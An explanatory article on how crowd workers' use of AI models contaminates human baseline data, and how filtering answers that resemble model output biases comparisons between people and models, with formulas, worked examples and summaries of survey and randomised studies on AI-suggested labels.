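# Filtering Suspected AI-Written Answers out of Human Data, and the Bias It Creates

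## How AI-written answers enter human data, and how researchers respond

Much of what researchers and AI companies know about human judgment comes from people who answer questions online for small payments. Some of those people now hand part of the work to a large language model (LLM, or "model" for short), an AI system that produces text in reply to a prompt. Researchers who want human answers try to find and delete the ones that came from a model. They can rarely see who wrote an answer, so they often delete answers that look like a model's, including some from people who think or write that way. When the data are used to compare people with models, these deletions change the result.

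### Crowd work and the human baseline

Crowd workers do small tasks through an online platform and earn a fee for each. For two decades the best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which opened in late 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers. Kauffman's (2026) *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* lists surveys, data collection, content moderation and AI training among the jobs clients posted there. Kauffman relied on the site for full-time work and describes the pay as typically low. Amazon set MTurk's permanent closure for September 30, 2026. Academic researchers also recruit through Prolific, a platform for research participants, and much of the recent evidence on AI use comes from there. On both platforms, workers who finish sooner usually earn more per hour, which is one reason to use a chatbot.

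Workers often supply annotations, which are labels, ratings or short texts about an item. Developers use them to train and test models. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests how well AI assistants support their users' agency, used 468 Prolific workers' ratings of 900 assistant replies to check an AI judge, OpenAI's o3. The judge's scores agreed fairly well with the average human score (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). Individual workers agreed less with the average of their fellow workers (0.32).

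A human baseline is the set of human answers or scores that researchers compare with a model's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving a large sample of adults the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark about decisions under imperfect rules, similarly gave crowd workers the same instructions as the models, except for the response format. Seven workers read each of the 1,200 scenarios and chose whether to comply with a rule, deviate from it or escalate the matter.

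Whether an undisclosed model answer does any harm depends on the purpose of the question. One of Amazon's customers paid workers to gather information from restaurant menus and websites. If a model reads the menu and gets the price right, that customer has lost nothing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that AI use threatens studies of attitudes or behaviour but matters less in factual or retrieval tasks.

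A human baseline can't tolerate AI-written answers, because its value depends on the answers coming from people. Even an excellent answer from a model is no evidence of what people say. If a model wrote some of the answers, the researcher is partly comparing a model with a model, so the measured gap between people and machines tends to shrink. When seven workers vote on each scenario, one choice copied from a model can reverse a four-to-three result. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, add that model answers vary less than human ones, so they also hide how much people disagree with each other. AI-written answers are a problem even for factual questions when the study is about what people know.

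### Forms of contamination

Contamination is the presence of answers that a model wrote or chose in data meant to come from people. It ranges from a little help from the model to answers with no human input, and Rilla and colleagues describe a continuum with "no clear cutoffs" between levels.

Some workers write their own answer and use a model only to correct the grammar, translate it or make it read better. Others paste the question into a model and submit its answer, sometimes without reading it. For example, an open-ended answer in one of Rilla and colleagues' studies contained the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

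Workers also ask chatbots which option to select and copy the answer, which leaves no prose to inspect. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers to the workers' submission records. They found AI assistance in only 1% of submissions, but 53% of the assisted ones involved a choice, rating or other bounded answer. Prolific's optional detector doesn't check these answers because it screens only open-ended questions.

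In full automation, a software agent built on a model reads the survey, clicks through the consent form and fills in every page. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a test in which nine such agents each took a survey forty times without human help, the same survey given to 3,242 Prolific participants. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than staying undetected on a platform, where an agent must also build a credible account history. One of these critics works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound, since a successful run through one questionnaire doesn't measure how many agents are answering real ones.

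Answers that a person writes and a chatbot polishes are hard to classify, even before anyone runs detection software, because their usefulness depends on what the researcher is studying. Suppose a worker writes four clumsy sentences against a new road and a chatbot smooths them. A researcher counting opinions can still use the answer, but it no longer shows a researcher of written argument how the worker argues in writing. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) therefore separates AI use that shapes the response process from use that affects only the response's surface expression.

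Sehgal and colleagues drew a similar line in their coding rules. They counted a submission as assisted only if ChatGPT had materially added to what the study set out to measure, and they put editing or translation of a participant's own answer in a separate category. Classifying submissions was still hard, even though they could read the conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between their automated classifier and a human coder was 0.76 on added content, but only 0.63 on whether ChatGPT had given usable help of any kind, including polishing and procedural advice.

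A researcher who has only the finished text has a much harder time judging how it was written. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, took 300 texts that people had written before LLMs were common, had five models polish them to varying degrees, and ran twelve AI-text detectors on the results. One detector, GLTR, flagged 7% of the untouched texts and 41% of those to which GPT-4o had made "extremely minor" changes. Another flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing, so its verdict was almost no help in judging how much the model had done. The polishing models are now old, but the ambiguity does not depend on which models were used.

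In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) found that AI-edited texts stayed close to their human originals on fourteen measures of style, such as variety of vocabulary, and lacked the pattern typical of text that a model had written from scratch. Given one edited and one purely human text, a classifier using those measures scored the edited one higher about 80% of the time, and a neural detector trained to spot editing did so 97% of the time. *MixDetect* (2026), a newer tool, estimates word by word how much an AI changed a text.

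The amount of AI editing doesn't show whose opinion an answer expresses. One worker can have a chatbot replace nearly every word of a sincere opinion, while another can ask the chatbot what to think and put its opinion in their own words.

Estimates of AI use vary considerably with the definition. In a pilot survey of Prolific workers in Germany for *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% said they used AI to generate or select answers, 73% said they did not use it, and the rest reported minor language revisions. Counting those revisions as AI use raises the reported share of AI users from 6% to 27%.

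### What researchers look for, and what they do

Velutharambath and colleagues ran an online survey from August 15, 2025 to March 15, 2026, asking researchers how they deal with AI-written answers in human data. They advertised it on social media and mailing lists, approached personal contacts, and e-mailed researchers whose recent computational linguistics papers seemed to involve human annotation. Of the 401 people who opened the survey, 162 finished it. The team dropped those who had taken less than two minutes and one who had not consented, which left 155. Nine of the 155 reported using generative AI for parts of their answers.

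The respondents were volunteers, and people already affected by the problem were probably more likely to reply. About 69% came from the engineering sciences, the category that includes language technology, so psychologists and social scientists, who depend heavily on the same platforms, are underrepresented.

One hundred of the respondents had run crowdsourcing studies with free-text answers, and 44 of those had observed AI use in their data. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% had observed it. These figures don't measure how many answers were affected. Some of the 56 researchers who had not observed AI use may have designed better studies, and others may never have checked for it.

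The 44 could name several signals that had made them suspicious. The last column below shows whether each signal depends on an answer looking like a model's.

| Signal | Share of the 44 | Depends on resemblance to model output? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-like writing style | 63.6% | Yes |
| Unusually fast completion | 63.6% | No |
| Overly fluent or generic answers | 43.2% | Yes |
| High similarity across workers | 31.8% | Indirectly |
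| Markup formatting left in the text | 31.8% | Partly |
| Close resemblance to known model output | 29.5% | Yes |
| The worker said so | 20.5% | No |
| Automated detector | 11.4% | Yes |

A resemblance filter removes an answer because it looks like model output. The filter may rely on a researcher's judgment of style, a direct comparison with chatbot answers, or a trained detector. Speed is a different sort of evidence because it concerns what the worker did, and Velutharambath and colleagues think it justifies excluding a careless answer whether a person or a model wrote it. Similarity across workers is harder to interpret, because two people's answers will resemble each other whether they copied from the same chatbot or hold the same common opinion.

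Of the 44, 56.8% excluded the suspect answers, 27.3% kept them with a label, 25.0% set them aside for separate analysis, and 13.6% kept them with no special treatment (some did more than one). Many also acted against the workers, with 38.6% rejecting submissions and the same share blocking people. The group most often excluded answers, and its most common evidence, apart from speed, was a judgment about style.

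Researchers disagree somewhat about whether that evidence is good enough. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human free text from AI-assisted text, while Rothschild and colleagues call the methods for detecting and mitigating AI assistance well established. Both cite work by Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues, which Velutharambath and colleagues read as showing that warnings and technical hurdles reduce AI use without ending it. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a warning can reduce copying in a study without identifying anyone who copied, which a filter has to do.

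Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to publish their exclusion rules and to compare results before and after filtering. The comparison shows whether a finding depends on the filter, but not which result is closer to the truth.

### The circularity, and how to measure a filter's errors

Suppose a magazine asks its readers what to bring to a dinner party. An editor suspects that some of them asked a chatbot, asks one the same question, and gets "a bottle of wine". The editor discards every response that says wine. The remaining answers are flowers, cheese and a board game, so the magazine reports that people, unlike chatbots, never bring wine to dinner. Yet perhaps no reader used a chatbot. The editor removed the answers that matched the chatbot's, so the remaining ones had to differ from it.

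The editor's suspicion was still reasonable. If many readers had copied their answers from a chatbot, keeping every answer would have exaggerated the taste for wine and made people look more like chatbots than they are. The editor cannot tell from the answers alone whether filtering them or keeping them all would be the bigger mistake. That depends on how often the filter errs, which researchers can describe with standard measures.

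The false positive rate is the share of human-written answers that a filter wrongly flags. The detection rate is the share of model-written answers that it correctly flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that a model wrote, which is the figure that matters when deciding whether to delete them. Precision can be calculated for any kind of flag. When Sehgal and colleagues checked 73 submissions that their classifier had marked as explicitly prohibiting AI use, they confirmed the prohibition in 61, a precision of 84%. They could not calculate a detection rate because they did not check the submissions that the classifier had left unmarked.

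Precision depends on the contamination rate, the share of answers in the dataset that a model wrote or chose. Most of the detectors that Saha and Feizi tested had false positive rates between 1% and 8% on untouched human text. If a model wrote 200 of 1,000 answers, a filter with a 5% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate catches 180 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 human answers, for a precision of 82%. If a model wrote only 20, the same filter catches 18 and wrongly flags 49 human answers, so precision drops to 27% and nearly three-quarters of the deleted answers are human.

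A false positive rate is also an average, and the rate may differ greatly between groups of people. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of human answers overall can keep every eccentric answer and still remove half of the fluent, conventional ones. The editor's filter, for example, removed only the people who would have brought wine, and it removed all of them.

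## Theory: how removing model-like answers shifts the human baseline

Even a filter that removes only some of the people who answer like a model changes the average answer among those who remain. The size of the change depends on how many human answers the filter removes and how much they differ from the ones it keeps.

### The bias formula

Let X be whatever a study measures in a human answer, such as a rating, a word count, or a value that is 1 if the person chose a certain option and 0 if not. The true average of X among human answers is μ. Let a(X) be the chance that the filter flags a human answer with value X. The average of a(X) over all human answers, written E[a(X)], is the false positive rate.

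The filter keeps a human answer with probability 1 − a(X), so the answers it tends to flag count for less in what remains:

mean of kept human answers = E[X(1 − a(X))] / (1 − E[a(X)])

The top of this fraction equals μ − E[X·a(X)]. To simplify it, take the covariance of a(X) and X, which is positive when the two rise together and negative when one rises as the other falls:

Cov(a(X), X) = E[X·a(X)] − μ·E[a(X)]

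Substituting for E[X·a(X)] turns the top of the fraction into μ(1 − E[a(X)]) − Cov(a(X), X). Dividing by 1 − E[a(X)] then gives

mean of kept human answers = μ − Cov(a(X), X) / (1 − E[a(X)])

The last term is the bias. If the filter tends to flag answers with a high X, the covariance is positive and the average of the kept answers is too low. If false flags are unrelated to X, the covariance is zero, and the filter shrinks the sample but doesn't distort the average.

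Equivalently, the filter shifts the human average by its false positive rate times the difference in average between the people it wrongly flags and the people it keeps. If a filter wrongly flags 5% of people, and their ratings average two points higher than the ratings of those it keeps, it lowers the human average by 0.1 points.

The bias is most serious when X measures closeness to a model. A resemblance filter flags close answers more often than distant ones, so a(X) rises with X and the covariance is positive. Removing falsely flagged answers therefore always moves the human average away from the model. With other outcomes, such as mood or income, it could raise the average, lower it or leave it unchanged.

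The derivation above applies an old result from survey statistics to a new kind of filter. Survey statisticians face the same problem when some people refuse to take part. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, gives the bias in terms of each person's chance of responding, and replacing that chance with 1 − a(X) produces the formula above. Bethlehem also gives a worst-case bias that, in standard deviations, depends only on the average response rate. For a filter, this means a false positive rate of 1% can move the human average by at most 0.10 standard deviations, and a rate of 5% by at most 0.23.

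A bigger sample doesn't reduce the bias from filtering. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains a related formula that Meng published in 2018, in which the error depends on the correlation between a person's answer and whether the dataset includes it. Nobody can estimate that correlation from the included answers alone. A researcher who filters is slightly better off than a pollster facing refusals, because the deleted answers are still available, but the researcher doesn't know which of them people wrote.

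*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* warns against "circular analysis", which includes reducing a dataset by a criterion that is inherently relevant to the outcome. Karch (2023) shows that removing outliers almost always invalidates confidence intervals and biases estimates, even when the removal is "hypothesis-blind", meaning that the researcher chooses the rule without looking at the hypothesis. A resemblance filter removes conventional answers rather than unusual ones, but like an outlier rule, it selects people by what they said.

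An early warning specifically about AI screening came from market research. In Greenbook's *The Cost of Being Wrong* (2024), Karine Pepin and Dan Wasserman argued that researchers who reject answers for seeming "too good" risk losing their best participants and biasing their findings. The direction of that bias is hard to guess in the consumer surveys they were writing about, but it is predictable when a study compares people with models.

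### A worked example

Suppose a survey question with several options, including M, receives 1,000 answers, 900 from people and 100 from a model. Forty percent of the people choose M, and the model always does, so the true gap between people and the model is 60 percentage points.

Without a filter, the researcher counts 360 M answers from humans and 100 from the model, so the measured share of M is 46.0% and the gap appears to be 54 points.

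Now the researcher applies a filter that catches 90% of the model-written answers. It also wrongly flags 20% of the people who chose M and 1% of the people who chose something else. This could happen if the filter uses the written explanation given with each choice, and people who choose M tend to explain it as a model would.

| Answers | Before filtering | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, all M | 100 | 90 | 10 |
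| Human, M | 360 | 72 | 288 |
| Human, other options | 540 | 5.4 | 534.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 167.4 | 832.6 |

Of the 832.6 answers that remain (counts are averages over many such surveys), 298 are M, or 35.8%. The apparent gap is now 64.2 points. The filter's precision is 90 out of 167.4, or about 54%, so nearly half of the deleted answers came from people.

The formula gives the same result. The false positive rate is 77.4 out of 900, or 8.6%. For a yes-or-no outcome, the covariance is the share choosing M, times the share not choosing it, times the difference between the two flag rates: 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.20 − 0.01) = 0.0456. Dividing by 1 − 0.086 gives a bias of 5.0 points, so 35.0% of the human answers that pass the filter are M. The ten model-written answers the filter misses raise the figure to 35.8%.

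The filter's two kinds of error therefore partly cancel. If the researcher improved the detection rate to 100% but left the false flags unchanged, the human baseline would become less accurate, because no AI answers would remain to offset the missing people.

### The break-even contamination rate

In this example, the filter reduces the error from 6.0 points to 4.2, even though it removes many people's answers. But whether it helps depends on the contamination rate. If a model wrote only 2% of the answers, the unfiltered share would be 1.2 points too high and the filtered share 4.8 points too low.

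The next table keeps the same people, model and filter, and varies only the contamination rate. The true gap is 60 points in every row.

| Contamination rate | Gap without filter | Gap with filter | Filter's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0 | 65.0 | 0% |
| 2% | 58.8 | 64.8 | 18% |
| 7.4% | 55.6 | 64.4 | 46% |
| 10% | 54.0 | 64.2 | 54% |
| 20% | 48.0 | 63.3 | 72% |
| 30% | 42.0 | 62.1 | 82% |

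To find where the filter starts to pay off, let c be the contamination rate. The unfiltered share of M is too high by 0.6c. After filtering, the share of M is

(0.32 − 0.22c) / (0.914 − 0.814c)

The numerator is the proportion of all original answers that are M and survive the filter, and the denominator is the proportion of all original answers that survive. The two errors are equal in size when c is about 7.4%. Filtering gives a more accurate figure than leaving the data alone only when c is above that rate.

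Real contamination rates may fall on either side of the 7.4% threshold, which is specific to the invented filter. Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT assistance in 1% of the submissions they studied, while Rilla and colleagues cite a crowd-work experiment in which up to 24% of workers used a model despite being asked not to. The general lesson matches the title of a commentary on outlier removal, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*.

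Velutharambath and colleagues' advice to report results both before and after filtering works fairly well here. With 10% contamination, the researcher would report 46.0% and 35.8%, and the true figure lies between them. Above about 43% contamination, both figures are too high, because the model-written answers that slip through the filter raise the estimate more than the false flags lower it.

The direction of an error may matter as well as its size. *Just Be Human* (2026), which tests whether cognitive biases can distinguish people from models, recruited 1,000 Prolific participants and excluded 86 for failed attention checks, missing or incomplete answers, or unusual completion times. It did not exclude anyone for sounding like a model. The paper acknowledges that some of the remaining answers may be AI-written, but points out that these would make people and models harder to separate, so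 its results are conservative.

By the same reasoning, a researcher who uses the invented survey to show that people and the model differ can treat the unfiltered 54 points as a cautious estimate, whereas the filtered 64.2 points exaggerates the finding. This assumes that the workers' chatbots answer roughly as the tested model does. If the researcher instead wants to show that people and models agree, the unfiltered figure is no longer cautious, because contamination makes that claim look stronger.

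### Why resemblance cannot reveal the contamination rate

A researcher who knew the contamination rate could decide whether to filter. Comparing the survey with a model's repeated answers to the same question isn't enough to estimate that rate, because the survey mixes human and model answers and the researcher has a separate sample of only the model's.

In the invented survey, the researcher sees that 46% of answers are M and knows that the model always chooses M. If no one used a model, then 46% of people choose M. If a model wrote 10% of the answers, as it actually did, then 40% of people choose M. If it wrote 20%, then 32.5% of people choose M, and if it wrote 46%, then no one does. All of these possibilities produce the same data, so a larger survey wouldn't help the researcher choose between them.

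In machine learning, this problem is called mixture proportion estimation. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that the proportion has no unique solution without some assumption about the unseen group, a point it credits to Blanchard and colleagues (2010). The usual assumption is "irreducibility", which means that the unseen group must not contain a portion that looks exactly like the known group. For AI-written answers, irreducibility requires that models give some kind of answer that people practically never give.

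If people do sometimes answer as models do, the standard methods overestimate contamination. They return the largest proportion that the data allow, which Yao and colleagues show is

true proportion + (1 − true proportion) × β

where β is the largest portion of the unseen group that looks like the known one. In the invented survey β is 0.4, because 40% of people answer exactly as the model does. The estimate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, so the method would blame a model for every M in the data. This is the editor's mistake with the wine, in mathematical form.

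Yao and colleagues propose reducing the error by moving a small set of ambiguous examples from the unseen group to the known one, but the estimate remains too high when the groups overlap. Their guarantee also holds only if some set of answers is rare enough among people, and no such set exists when the only options are M and everything else.

A telltale phrase, like the remark about confusion in Rilla and colleagues' study, can sometimes be used to estimate the contamination rate. Suppose a model puts the phrase in 2% of its answers and people never use it. If it appears in 0.2% of survey answers, the contamination rate is about 10%. But the researcher has to know the 2% figure, which depends on the chatbots and prompts that workers used. Workers who read what they paste may also delete the phrase. Even where irreducibility holds, *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021) notes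 that in the worst case, estimates can approach the true value arbitrarily slowly as data accumulate.

The alternative is to accept a range. Horowitz and Manski's *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995) showed that researchers can bound a population average even when contamination means they can't estimate it exactly. Suppose the researcher in the example has good outside evidence that models wrote at most 15% of the answers. Then between 36.5% and 46% of people choose M, and the gap is between 54 and 63.5 points. The filtered gap of 64.2 falls outside that range, so the researcher would know that the filter had removed too many people.

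### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Outside knowledge can also take the form of the filter's error rates. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with an imperfect medical test, and Rogan and Gladen published a simple correction for it in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the fact that positive results come from two sources. In the terms of AI filtering,

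flagged share = detection rate × c + false positive rate × (1 − c)

where c is again the contamination rate. Solving for c gives

c = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

The filter in the invented survey flags 16.74% of the answers, which overstates AI use by two-thirds. The correction gives (0.1674 − 0.086) / (0.90 − 0.086) = 0.10, the true share.

The correction fails if the detection rate equals the false positive rate, because the filter then flags people and models equally often. It can also produce an impossible answer, such as a negative contamination rate, if the error rates are incompatible with the observed share of flagged answers. Even a possible answer can be very imprecise. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV, and get a corrected figure of 2.4% with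 a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty arises because the validation study estimated the false positive rate from only 32 uninfected people.

A resemblance filter's false positive rate also changes with people's opinions. The invented filter flags 20% of human M answers and 1% of the rest, so its overall rate is 8.6% when 40% of people choose M. On another question, where 70% choose M, the rate is 14.3%. A researcher who reused the 8.6% for that question would estimate contamination at 16% when it was 10%. Edwards and colleagues warn in general that error rates must carry over from the validation study to the main one. For these filters, they may not carry over even from one question to the next.

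Researchers often estimate the false positive rate from answers that predate chatbots. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) counts flags on surveys from before 2022 as false positives, and Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, do the same with computer science papers. One of their methods attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers from 2020–2022 to models, so they applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to each group separately. But old text can't be used to estimate the detection rate. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checks false positives on essays from before ChatGPT, but can't estimate how many AI-written essays its detectors miss, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI.

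Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate version in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They combine two detectors, estimate false positive rates partly from web pages collected before 2022, and take detection rates from labeled test sets. The error rates can vary by language and other characteristics, and uncertainty about them makes the final estimates less precise. They estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

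Visokay and colleagues wanted to estimate the share of AI text, but that estimate alone doesn't correct a human baseline. After the correction, the researcher in the example knows that a model wrote about 100 of the 1,000 answers, but the filtered data are still 35.8% M because they lack the 72 human M answers that the filter removed.

The researcher can get a better estimate from the unfiltered data. If 10% of the answers came from a model that always outputs M, then M's share of the human answers is (46 − 10) / 90, or 40%. This recovers the true average without deciding who wrote any particular answer, but only because the researcher knows how the workers' model answers.

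Another option is to keep the filtered data and give more weight to the kinds of answers that the filter removes too often. Each surviving M answer would count as 1/0.8 answers and each of the others as 1/0.99. The result is 40.8% M, which is slightly high because the ten leftover model answers also get extra weight. This method requires a separate false positive rate for each kind of answer. It can't help the magazine editor, because every mention of wine is gone from the list and there is nothing left to reweight.

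### When the bias is negligible

The case for filtering is strong when the filter rarely flags human-written answers. Rilla and colleagues call it "essential to filter out suspicious responses" but also warn against excluding genuine participants.

Suppose the filter in the example made a tenth as many false flags, wrongly flagging 2% of human M answers and 0.1% of other human answers. With 10% contamination, the filtered share of M would be 40.2%, very close to the true human share, while the unfiltered share would still be 46%. The break-even contamination rate would drop from 7.4% to about 0.7%. The circularity would remain, but with a filter this good its effect would be too small to matter in most studies.

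Even in the worst case, a low false positive rate changes the human baseline only slightly. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of people, and all of them chose M, the human share of M falls from 40% to 39.4%. A researcher with good evidence of a 1% false positive rate on the same kind of question can therefore ignore this bias when interpreting a gap of 60 points, but not a gap of one point.

A low error rate limits bias in averages much more than it limits bias in measures of overlap. For example, a researcher might want to know whether any people write answers as close to a model's as the model's own answers are to each other. A filter that removes the closest 1% of human answers hardly changes the average closeness, but it may remove every person the researcher was looking for. If it does, the researcher would report that no humans answer like the model, when one in a hundred does.

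A higher rate of false flags can also be harmless if the flags are unrelated to the outcome. If the invented filter flagged 8.6% of people regardless of what they chose, the surviving human answers would still be 40% M. A filter that reacts to prose style might come close to this in a study that measures, for example, reaction times, but it is less likely to in one that measures writing or reasoning. In Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner's (2025) *Detecting AI-Generated Survey Responses*, the human answers that a detector wrongly flagged averaged 49 words, against 9 for those it classified correctly. At a false positive rate of 1%, removing the flagged answers would shorten the average human answer by 0.4 words, or about 5%.

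Researchers can test for independence by running the filter on answers that certainly came from people and comparing the flag rates for different values of X. An overall false positive rate is not enough to establish independence, and neither are equal flag rates in two groups, as political scientists have shown for a similar practice in experiments. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, examined studies that give people different texts, test whether they understood them, and drop those who fail. They found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped people based on this check or another one given after the treatment.

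The wording participants see can affect whose answers an AI filter flags. Suppose researchers describe a policy in two ways, and the filter flags 8% of the human answers to each. If it mostly flags supporters under one wording and opponents under the other, removing those answers will create a difference in measured support between the wordings, even though the flag rates are identical.

Aronow and colleagues showed this effect in practice when they repeated an experiment on support for a nuclear strike with 2,733 MTurk workers. The original study had dropped people who failed the check, and found that support rose steadily as the conventional alternative became less effective. When the replication kept everyone, support was practically the same whether the conventional strike had a 70% or a 45% chance of success. Many of the people the check would have excluded had understood a moderate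 difference as a large one, but they still belonged to the public whose opinion the study was about.

Their remedy is to run the check before the treatment, so the treatment can't affect who passes. A researcher comparing two wordings could likewise screen people on an earlier writing sample, which would remove the same sort of person from both groups. The comparison between wordings would then be fair for the people who remain, but a human baseline would still be biased because both groups would lack people who habitually write like a model.

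## Randomised experiments: how far visible model answers pull human labels

Keeping answers that a model influenced pulls a human baseline toward that model, although filtering can push the baseline away. Researchers can measure the pull by showing the model's answers to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. They don't need a detector because they already know who was shown the answers.

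### Crowd workers with suggested labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) preregistered their hypotheses and then ran a randomised experiment in which 410 Prolific workers made more than 7,000 annotations.

The workers read short quotes from recorded community conversations and ticked every theme that applied. The main dataset paired 200 quotes from New York City discussions about COVID-19 with 20 possible labels, such as "Family & Friends" for speakers whose relatives had influenced a health decision. A second dataset had 200 quotes from conversations before Boston's 2021 mayoral election. Five workers annotated each quote, and a label normally counted if at least three of them chose it.

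For the New York quotes, a control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels, each in a different format: a list headed "Suggested tags", a list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and highlighted options on the form. The instructions said workers "may use" the suggestions. Further groups repeated the "Suggested tags" test with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, and with the Boston quotes.

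The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels for the New York quotes that workers also chose, by how many of the five workers had to agree.

| Workers who had to agree | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Highlighting the options produced the most unanimous agreement. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them. Of the labels Llama suggested, 65% were chosen by a majority of workers.

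Even when annotators saw no suggestions, majorities endorsed 40% of GPT-4's labels, so a match with the model is weak evidence that anyone consulted it. Filters that flag answers for resembling model output have the same problem, shown here in an experiment where the researchers controlled people's exposure to the model.

The suggestions could also have led an analyst to a different conclusion about why people got vaccinated, although the quotes were the same. Without suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of three personal motives for health decisions, with 4 occurrences. In the group that saw the plain list, it occurred 19 times and tied for second.

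The suggestions did not save time. Workers in the New York control group spent an average of 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those who saw GPT-4's labels. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. Unusually fast completion, one of the most common signals in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, would not have identified the assisted workers.

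### The effect on a model's score

Schroeder and colleagues then scored each model against the workers' majority labels, as a developer would when testing it. They used F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are also among the majority labels) and recall (the share of the majority labels that the model also gave).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model applies a label to 20 quotes, the human majority applies it to 25, and 15 quotes are in both sets. Precision is then 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

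GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions in a plain list. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when measured against the labels of workers who had seen Llama's suggestions. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so the entire improvement came from the change in human labels.

GPT-4's score rose on 19 of the 20 labels and stayed at 0.81 on the other, discussion of a post-pandemic future. The largest increase was for "Health Education & Support", from 0.20 to 0.76. The control group's majority applied that label to only 13 quotes, so the size of the increase is imprecise.

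If workers secretly use a chatbot, researchers may end up testing a model against people who have just read its answers. Llama's labels matched GPT-4's with an average F1 of 0.62, higher than either model's score against the control group, so answers copied from one model could also inflate the other's score.

### What random assignment adds

A control group shows what people choose without suggestions, and random assignment makes it comparable with the assisted groups. Careless workers and AI enthusiasts are then about equally common in each group, so a large difference in labels must come from the suggestions. Comparing suspected chatbot users with everyone else can't isolate the effect of AI, because the two groups might have answered differently anyway.

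Schroeder and colleagues write that each worker took part in only one condition, but they don't explain how they allocated workers. Slight differences between the groups couldn't explain a rise from 40% to more than 80%, but they might explain the smaller differences between the three displays. Some workers in the control group may also have consulted a chatbot on their own. If so, their labels were closer to the model's, and the experiment underestimates the effect of showing model answers.

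### Experts and later studies

Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from this influence. In an earlier and much smaller study, *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to give each paragraph of interviews about AI policy in India any of 20 topics. Each expert worked on one transcript alone and another with GPT-4's topics already attached. The four transcripts averaged 44 paragraphs.

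Choi and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches expected by chance. The four experts' agreement with the model averaged 43.9% when they didn't see its suggested topics and 71.5% when they did. Agreement rose for every expert, by between 3 and 55 percentage points. Some of that variation may come from the transcripts, since no expert annotated the same one twice.

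The reported p-value is about 10⁻¹⁴, but the calculation treats paragraphs as independent evidence even though only four people made all the decisions. Choi and colleagues also don't say that the order of the two conditions was random. The study is therefore good evidence that suggestions can sway experts, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much they sway a typical expert.

Unlike the crowd workers, the experts became much faster. Their average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute, excluding one expert slowed by interruptions. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gain among experts who extracted event details from news reports. They adopted 60% of the details the AI proposed, and extraction took 25% less time.

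Suggestions may also narrow what people look for. Before the same experts assigned topics, Choi and colleagues had them list topics from other interviews. Two experts without suggestions listed 27 topics between them, while two who saw GPT-4's list settled on 12. GPT-4's list omitted policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on including in the final list. With two people in each group, personal habits could explain part of the difference.

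*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), a later study, found a weaker pull. Eighteen volunteers annotated ambiguous videos with and without suggestions from an image-recognition system. The suggestions cut average annotation time by 23%, but agreement rose only from 0.62 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect, and the variety of labels hardly changed.

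The volunteers kept 24% of the suggested segments unchanged and relabeled half. People may follow suggestions less when they can see that many are wrong, although Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that their study is too small to rule out subtler influence.

### When closer agreement means better answers

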